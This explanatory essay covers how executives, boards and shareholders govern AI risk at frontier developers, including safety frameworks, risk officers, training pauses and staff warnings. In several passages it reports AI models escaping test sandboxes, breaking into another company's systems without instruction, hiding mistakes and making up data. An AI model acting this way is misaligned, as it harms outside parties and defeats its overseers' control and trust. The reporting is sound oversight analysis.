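# How executives, boards and investors manage AI risk, and how organisations prepare for AI disruption

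## Who has a say in a company's decisions about AI risk?

Companies make most of the important decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), including which systems to train, how to test them, when to sell them and what work to hand over to them. Some of these decisions carry serious risks for the company or for people with no connection to it. Within a company, executives, directors and shareholders have authority over these decisions. Executives run the business, directors sit on the board that hires and supervises the executives, and shareholders own the company and elect the directors. Employees, lenders and regulators also have influence, mostly from outside this chain of authority.

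In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends partly on people's choices and is not fixed. For instance, whether someone can use an AI model (the trained program behind a chatbot or similar product) to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable models, so he has an interest in this argument, which also justifies building them. But if he is even partly right, it matters a good deal who makes the choices and who can stop them.

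### Executives, directors and shareholders

The chief executive and other senior managers run the company day to day. They spend the budget, hire the staff and choose the products. The board picks the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest spending, and decides how much risk the company will accept. Some directors are also executives. Independent directors are not employees and have no material business ties to the company, so they have less to lose by objecting. Shareholders elect the board, normally once a year, and vote on a few other basic matters, such as a sale of the company.

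The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a non-binding standard from an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a practical reason for this division. Shareholders differ too much in their aims and abilities, and markets move too fast, for anyone to run a company by "shareholder referendum".

Dismissal follows the same chain of authority. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. The board usually appoints and removes the senior executives. In 2015 a Delaware court struck down a company rule that let shareholders dismiss executives directly, because it would have kept directors from "one of their most important functions", as the law firm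 Hodgson Russ recounts in *Gorman v. Salamone*. A majority owner who wants a different chief executive therefore has to change the board first, unless the company's founding charter expressly allows a more direct route. Directors cannot remove one another either. Mondaq's legal briefing *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* says only shareholders have that power, so a board majority that finds a colleague reckless or too timid can only outvote that person.

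A company's charter may also let one class of shares elect its own directors, and it may give some directors more votes than others. Where a founder or a trust holds such shares, people who buy ordinary stock may have very little say over who runs the company.

### Employees, lenders and regulators

Working for an American company does not give someone a vote for its directors. In some other countries, workers' representatives often sit on a separate supervisory board above the managers. Where workers have no such seats, their influence depends on what they know and how badly the company needs them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believed the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. Accounts like these show that people close to the models are worried, but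 not whether they are right.

Lenders do not vote for directors, although the OECD lists creditors among the groups whose interests a board should take into account. A bank can influence a company by attaching conditions to a loan, charging more for it or refusing to lend.

Regulators can forbid a product, fine its maker or impose conditions wherever a law gives them the power. In Europe, makers of general-purpose AI who sign a code of practice are asked to model the large-scale risks of their systems (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). Amodei wants American lawmakers to require risk assessments and outside audits, and to limit the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

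### Developers and deployers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is an organisation that uses AI systems in its own work or products, usually systems that somebody else built: a hospital, a bank, a chain of shops. (OpenAI and others sometimes keep the word for businesses that serve AI applications to the public.)

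The two need separate treatment because their mistakes differ in how far the harm spreads. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of its models' hacking ability, for which the company had reduced their safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then into those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, which was not involved in the test and had bought nothing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contrasts aircraft, which start to endanger people when they fly, with frontier models, which can do harm while their makers are still working on them.

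A deployer's errors mostly harm its customers, its staff and itself, though an electricity company that let an AI system run its grid could harm a whole region. Frontier developers are also deployers, since they use their own models at work.

### The risks, and who bears them

Six kinds of risk come up again and again. The examples of liability, job loss and disruption below are invented, but ordinary enough.

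- Misuse: a criminal uses a model to steal passwords or to find a weak point in a hospital's software.
- Models acting outside their instructions, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.
- Security failures: a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and runs it without the developer's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had put back the training of its next model partly to tighten security around the weights.
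- Legal liability: a lender's AI system turns down applicants on unlawful grounds, and the applicants sue.
- Job loss: an insurer gives its claims queue to AI and closes the department that used to handle it.
- Wider social disruption: hundreds of insurers do the same within two years, and the damage reaches towns that lived off those offices and young people who would have started careers there.

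*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) names loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as serious risks and adds that commercial incentives can make them worse. This is because some of the harm falls on people outside the deal, which economists call an externality. Suppose a developer sells a subscription to a criminal gang, which uses it to break into a water company. The developer keeps its fee, while the water company's customers, who had no part in the sale, pay for the damage.

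Whether a company counts harm to outsiders as a risk depends on how it defines risk. Touzet and colleagues adopt the definition in an international product-safety standard, under which risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, whoever suffers it. They set aside another well-known standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, because it concerns an organisation's own affairs more than society at large. A developer that used only the narrower definition might notice an injury to strangers only if it led to a lawsuit, a new law or a lost customer.

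### Managing risk and governing it

Risk management is the work of finding, measuring and reducing risks. Campos and colleagues propose that a company start by stating its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed. The company then chooses measurable signs of danger and decides what protection each one requires. In their hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, the developer must reach a set level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If it cannot reach that level, development stops until it can.

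A 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million a year. If outsiders would bear the whole loss, the developer's own expected loss could be zero, so a developer that sets its own risk tolerance may set it too high. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set the tolerance, though for different reasons. They say the choice calls for a democratically legitimate process, and that regulators commonly make it in other high-risk industries. American aviation authorities, for example, set it for airliners at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set its own tolerance in these terms. They also concede that nobody can yet reliably convert a test score into an amount of damage, so a precise-looking tolerance may rest on a lot of expert guesswork.

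Risk governance determines who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. It is built around risk owners, the managers who decide whether to accept, reduce or refuse particular risks and who answer for those decisions. Many companies divide responsibility into three lines: managers own the risks, a separate risk function advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. A company can be good at managing risk but bad at governing it. For example, excellent tests achieve little if the only person who reads the results has a bonus that depends on the launch date.

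### One release, from plan to market

Larkfield, a hypothetical frontier developer, is incorporated in Delaware and publicly traded. It wants to train a new model and sell access to it.

Objections are least disruptive before training begins. Executives propose the project and name a risk owner for each serious danger. The board approves the budget and the risk tolerance, and a bank that lends money for the computers can attach conditions to the loan. Larkfield's shareholders have no vote on the project. Campos and colleagues want most of the risk work done before training, because strong security takes a long time to build and there is no pressure yet to meet a release date.

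The people closest to a model are likely to see trouble first once training is under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, several senior managers would review the documents and each could veto the run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. OpenAI presented these as early guidelines and expects to revise them. If Larkfield adopted them, its head of safety, who might otherwise only be able to protest, could stop the model's training without anyone else's agreement.

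Suppose the tests then show that the model can break into well-defended computers. OpenAI faced this with its Astra model, which it judged to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the published policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, according to its *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger safeguards, so a threshold like this can require more protection without forbidding a release. Larkfield could also let outsiders examine the model, as OpenAI began to do in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Larkfield would still have to decide what to do with the assessors'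 evidence.

Executives normally decide whether to release a model, and they do sometimes refuse. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". No shareholder, court or regulator had to force the delay, although the whole industry was under political pressure at the time.

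Larkfield's board can overrule its executives, demand more tests or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive. Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, so a small group of directors can make the final decisions on safety. According to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), another Chinese news report, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board makes the final decision on the safety of new models. Christiano (2026), who now sits on the committee, describes its role more loosely in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, as "overseeing risk management". The difference matters because a committee that oversees may learn of a decision only after executives have made it. Directors also depend heavily on what executives tell them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on executives' reports, but their duty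 of oversight also requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system for reporting serious risks.

The government may step in next, even without a specific law. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one. If officials asked the same of Larkfield, its executives would have to weigh the lost sales against the damage from a dispute with the people who write the rules.

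Companies that deploy a model then decide what it may do. A bank might buy Larkfield's model to draft letters but not let it move money. This can protect the bank's own customers, but the bank has no control over what Larkfield's other customers do with the model or who might steal the weights.

Shareholders come last, and they cannot order a recall. If they dislike the release, they can sell their shares, sue, vote against directors or put forward a shareholder proposal, a request that goes to a vote at the annual meeting and is usually not binding. But executives watch the share price, which does not always fall when a company is cautious. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the delay was a small sacrifice. Abandoning the model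 would be a harder test, because shareholders collect the profit from a release and bear only part of any harm to outsiders.

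## Which executive decides whether a risky AI system goes ahead?

At most frontier developers, the chief executive has a large say in whether to train or release a risky model. Some companies also require a second senior manager to agree, and some have a committee that advises leaders before they decide. Companies publish these rules in their safety frameworks, some in much more detail than others. Banks and many other large companies have a standard way of dividing up such decisions, which is a useful comparison for the AI industry.

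### The three lines

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, has a new model that can write working attack code, and the head of product wants to sell access to it. Schuett (2022) explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* how a company could divide the work of deciding whether to do so.

The people who build and sell the model are the first line of defence. Larkfield's head of product is responsible for the risk of misuse, and must find out how criminals might use the model, estimate the damage, choose the safeguards and tell the board how much risk remains. Schuett assigns this job to such managers because they are closest to the risk.

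The second line is a risk team that does not release products itself. A chief risk officer normally leads it. The team helps the builders with matters they may know little about, such as the law or the design of safety tests. It also challenges them, for example by asking whether the testers tried as hard as a real criminal would, or whether anyone has planned for the model being stolen.

Internal audit, the third line, checks the other two. Its staff work for the company but report to the board, so the managers they criticise cannot easily suppress their findings. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes the chief risk officer, who reports how much risk there is, from the head of audit, who tells the board how far to trust that report.

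In Schuett's account, the second line is part of management, like the first, and only audit is independent of management. Larkfield's chief risk officer would still work under the chief executive, but with a direct line to the board's risk committee, the officer could also raise concerns there.

Keeping adviser and owner apart avoids a conflict of interest. A risk owner has to weigh danger against revenue, deadlines and perhaps a year of the team's work. If the same person also measures the danger, the easiest way to meet the deadline is to underestimate the danger slightly. Even an honest manager with a launch in three weeks may believe that one alarming test result was a fluke.

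Risk officers take the blame for disasters but get little credit for useful products, so they would probably reject too many systems if given the final decision. This is another reason to leave that decision with someone accountable for both the harm and the benefits.

### A fuller design for a frontier developer

Campos and colleagues, whose proposals on risk tolerance are discussed in the previous section, also recommend a management structure for frontier developers. They take most of it from older industries.

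Each serious risk has an owner, a named senior manager. Larkfield might give misuse to its head of product and theft of the weights to its head of security. A senior risk committee makes the larger decisions, under rules the company wrote in advance about which results allow a launch and which forbid it. One advantage of a committee is that it can consider how risks interact. The head of security may be satisfied with the protection around a model that writes ordinary code, but that protection may be far too weak once tests show that the model can plan cyberattacks.

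The company also needs a fast way to report bad news, which risk managers call escalation. A Larkfield engineer might find on a Saturday night that a model in training has got out of its test environment. Without an agreed procedure, the engineer would have to work out whom to call, and whoever answered would have to work out whether they were allowed to stop a very expensive run. Campos and colleagues want the procedure settled beforehand because AI risks can change quickly.

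Their chief risk officer is accountable for whether this process works, but owns none of the risks. The officer's staff, the central risk function, tracks every risk, challenges the owners and prepares the information that goes to senior managers and the board. The same staff would naturally keep the risk register, a running list that shows who owns each risk, how large it is before and after safeguards, and what the owner will do next.

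Somebody has to gather this information deliberately. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have reasons to report good news and withhold bad news, so the people at the top may see only a small fraction of what they need.

### Who signs off at five developers

Anthropic has the most developed published rules of the five. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company's own experts assess its models and draft a risk report every three to six months. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. Based on the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight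 body outside the board.

The order changes when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed. The argument is that rivals' models already create much of the danger, so one more model adds little. In these cases, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The extra check is sensible because every company in a race can make the same argument at the same time.

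Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a chief risk officer but approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and so owns at least part of the risk. The officer also interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear and receives reports of possible breaches, although staff can also report these to someone else. The design proposed by Campos and colleagues would split these duties, since an officer who approved a release has a stake in finding that it complied with the rules. But requiring the officer's signature as a second approval lets the officer block a decision, which an adviser could not do. Anthropic's published procedures contain no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

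Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers how the company reviews models before its own staff use them. It also includes Claude's review of part of the risk assessment. This review might catch errors, but it doesn't make the assessment more independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the easiest source for comparing the other four companies. It covers the versions of their frameworks in force in 2025. Companies revise these frameworks often (Anthropic has issued five versions in 2026 alone), so some details may have changed.

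OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to separating advice from decision-making. Staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk would remain and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework's weakness is that the leadership may also decide without the group taking part. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed giving senior managers a veto, which would go well beyond advice.

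Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework, but does not explain whether those bodies advise or oversee. The company also keeps a good deal of discretion over when to update its safeguards.

Meta has clearer rules on who decides about a launch and on what basis, and it promises to stop development if its safeguards fail. However, the promise applies when a model would "uniquely enable" one of the threats Meta has described, so it might not cover a danger that someone else's model already poses.

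Stelling and colleagues found xAI's rules for deciding whether a risky system goes ahead vague, and found no formal reporting of risk to senior managers or the board. The company wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were material and unjustifiable, which lets its executives decide whether to do so.

### What the framework scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks to find out what these documents commit a company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from the design by Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a moderately developed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we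 may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic came top with 34% overall and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The five companies discussed above scored as follows on governance.

| Developer | All governance criteria | Executive risk officer | Central risk function | Senior risk committee | Internal audit |
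|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight companies in the group scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for similar roles. No company had a full central risk function. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, with 50%, because it had teams with the authority to intervene. A company that matched the best governance practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. Most of the missing practices therefore already exist somewhere in the industry, and copying another company's management structure is easier than inventing a new safety technique.

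A zero in the table means that the framework does not mention the role, though someone at the company may still do the work. A company can also promise something and then not do it. For example, xAI promised to share its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests.

The scores also depend on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which developed the standard they applied and helped to write G42's framework, which finished third. They disclose both facts. They put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at safety practices beyond the frameworks and placed Google DeepMind far above Meta. Stelling and colleagues were generous even in giving Anthropic's officer 75%, since they could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or advises on them.

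The largest documented change since the study is at Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026. The study scored the May 2025 version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original approach, in which Anthropic set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. By 2025 the policy already let Anthropic consider lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The current policy loosens the commitment further. Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should have, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

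Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and it did introduce the regular risk reports. But it also gave the two executives more discretion. They used to decide mainly whether safeguards met a standard the company had set beforehand. Now they also judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, sometimes considering what competitors are doing. That discretion makes it more important that someone with no stake in the release can challenge them. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December 2026.

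### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report on 17 August and the next day added a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had not disbanded the team. The research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by then.

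The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now take responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. The accounts differ on whether what remains is still a team.

Constantin worried that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this, since one executive, Jain, receives reports from every area. It leaves open whether anyone under Jain combines those reports, as a central risk function would, and whether Jain is also responsible for releasing models on time. These questions matter more than the team's name, because a biosecurity expert who reports to a product manager is in the first line, however good the expert is.

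Schuett observed in 2022 that technical safety teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and thought AI companies should generally avoid giving them the second line's work. Keeping the Preparedness team in its old form would not alone have given OpenAI a second line.

### Deciding while rivals keep going

On the day of that denial, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test models. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the slowdown also covered the release of new models. Yet by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. The pause and the launch are compatible, because a pause in training need not delay a model that is already trained, but the word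 "pause" can suggest a wider stop than the company has made.

Beaumont reported that OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they had also delayed work on the company's next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). In September OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan, but it did so because it was short of computing power, not for safety reasons.

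Anthropic announced its own delay on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay. The company also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

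In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a company's three-month lead if its rivals kept going, but OpenAI was delaying a model too. Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement. Nolan noted that it came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally.

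According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. The frameworks leave more room for competition. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic could consider rivals' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's current policy does commit the company to delay if it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last as long as Anthropic needs to make a strong safety case, but the commitment lapses once the company believes it no longer has a significant lead.

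Anthropic's reason for this is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. That could well be true, but it also means that each company's caution depends on its opinion of its rivals, and executives may find it convenient to think badly of them.

One remedy is for rival companies to slow down together. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A joint pause is legally risky in the United States because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a pause in training can look like such an agreement.

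Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

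Both chief executives have a point. A company can test its models, guard its weights and delay its own training without anyone's permission. But it can't ensure on its own that its rivals also wait, and competition from them makes waiting expensive. An antitrust waiver, however, could let companies use safety talks to keep out smaller competitors or hold up prices. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

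The subscribers may struggle to win, because American courts usually require more than similar behaviour as evidence of an agreement. The suit could still affect what executives are willing to say in public. OpenAI published its post of 30 November a few hours after Amodei published his. OpenAI may simply have wanted to respond to a rival's news, but a plaintiff's lawyer could cite the timing as evidence of an agreement.

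Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law need not agree with one another. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards as a starting point. Until such a law exists, each chief executive has to decide alone how much of a lead to give up.

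### Does a separate risk officer help?

The best argument for a separate risk officer is that a chief executive racing competitors to release a model has a strong incentive to believe it is safe enough. A risk officer with no stake in the launch can disagree, and can compare dangers that separate teams see only in part. The officer also gives the board's part-time outside members a second source of information inside the company.

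Critics raise several objections to the three lines, many of which Schuett collects. Extra layers cost money and take time. Risk staff often lack the expertise to challenge the builders, and may see only what the builders choose to show them. This is a serious problem at a frontier developer, because the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who made it. A risk team that can't challenge them may end up only checking that everyone has filled in the forms.

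Another objection is that having a risk department lets everyone else stop worrying about risk. If three groups check a model, each may assume that the others have caught any problems, and engineers may come to treat safety as another department's job.

Evidence from other industries does little to show whether the three lines model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of its effect on risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, although perceived risk is a weak measure of actual risk. Past scandals at companies with three lines are slight evidence against the model, unless those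 companies had set it up badly, while its popularity slightly favours it, unless companies were copying one another.

The case for a separate officer therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning seems sound, and several of the objections are about how to set up the job. A company can reduce the danger that responsibility shifts away from the builders by naming one owner for each risk, who must sign the decision and record the reasons for rejecting any advice. It can hire risk staff who have trained models. Slower decisions matter less when a mistake could be catastrophic, and Schuett argues that companies facing such risks should accept some duplicated work to leave fewer gaps.

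It is harder to say how much power the officer should have. An officer who can only advise is easy to ignore, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could be under the 2025 framework. An officer with a veto shares responsibility for the decision, and may come under the same pressure as the chief executive. A middle course is to let the officer delay a release. Larkfield's risk officer could hold one for a week while the board's risk committee read the objection, and the chief executive would then have to defend the launch to the committee.

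## What happens when employees warn executives about a danger?

A chief executive, risk officer or board committee can hold back a dangerous model only if someone tells them it is dangerous. That person is usually a much more junior engineer or tester.

A warning can fail at several points. The tester may miss the problem for lack of time or access to the right records. Someone who notices it may keep quiet for fear of losing their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement. A manager may tone the message down before passing it on, or not pass it on at all. The executive who reads it may understand it and go ahead anyway. An anonymous hotline helps when staff are afraid or managers are obstructive, but it can't do much about an executive who has heard the warning and disagrees.

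The risk of losing money can also keep employees quiet. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

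### Two emails at OpenAI

Some months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during the tests meant to measure and secure them. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. The two employees said the company added no safeguards.

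The Times saw the emails, so there is good evidence for the warning, but the claim that no safeguards followed relies on the employees' word. The monitoring they wanted also might not have prevented the break-in, since monitoring can reveal an escape without stopping it. Whatever happened later, the executives' reply is troubling because they answered a safety concern by citing a deadline.

The employees seem to have reached people with real authority. OpenAI staff told the Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, also says a spokesman responded that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns, but needed to improve faster. The company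 was slowing some of its research and changing how it secured its tests.

An email like this can also bypass the formal sign-off on a release. If executives deal with the email themselves, the staff who advise on the model's risks may never see it.

### Who decides what outsiders learn

In September OpenAI set up a framework for reporting misalignment, or model behaviour that its developers did not intend, and disclosed six new incidents under it, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Models had tried to get into outside systems without being told to in some of these cases, and had hidden their mistakes or made up data in others.

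Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. 杨 reports that OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour. OpenAI may have worse controls, or it may search harder for incidents and publish more of them. If the public and investors treat every disclosure as proof of carelessness, executives will have a reason to disclose less.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the dismissals described below showed that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. California requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to the state but keeps those reports confidential. Outsiders therefore depend on employees to learn whether a company's published list of incidents is complete.

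### Older complaints about security

There had been warnings before the two emails. In November Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had complained about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of the story, cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

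One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. AI agents have made this more dangerous, because they can search a huge, confusing codebase much faster than a human thief can. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the repository did not contain the models' weights.

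Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it. But the device has little to do with how OpenAI stores its code, so it does not prove the older complaints were right.

In August 2026 the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that is accurate, OpenAI could find the staff quickly once its leaders made security a priority. Years of complaints had not achieved this, in the view of the people who made them.

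### The dismissed researchers' letter

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

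OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

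Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Directors and senior executives knew that Balesni was negotiating with other companies about keeping models monitorable, and he says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, that it didn't, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

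These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation as the work went on. All three could have acted in good faith and still shared or seen something the company had good reason to protect. Outsiders cannot judge this without the policies and the investigation's findings, and a company may be unable to publish those findings without revealing its secrets.

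Whoever is right, the effect on other staff is the same. If they can't tell which conversation with an outside expert led to a colleague losing their job, their safest course is to have fewer such conversations. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to say publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

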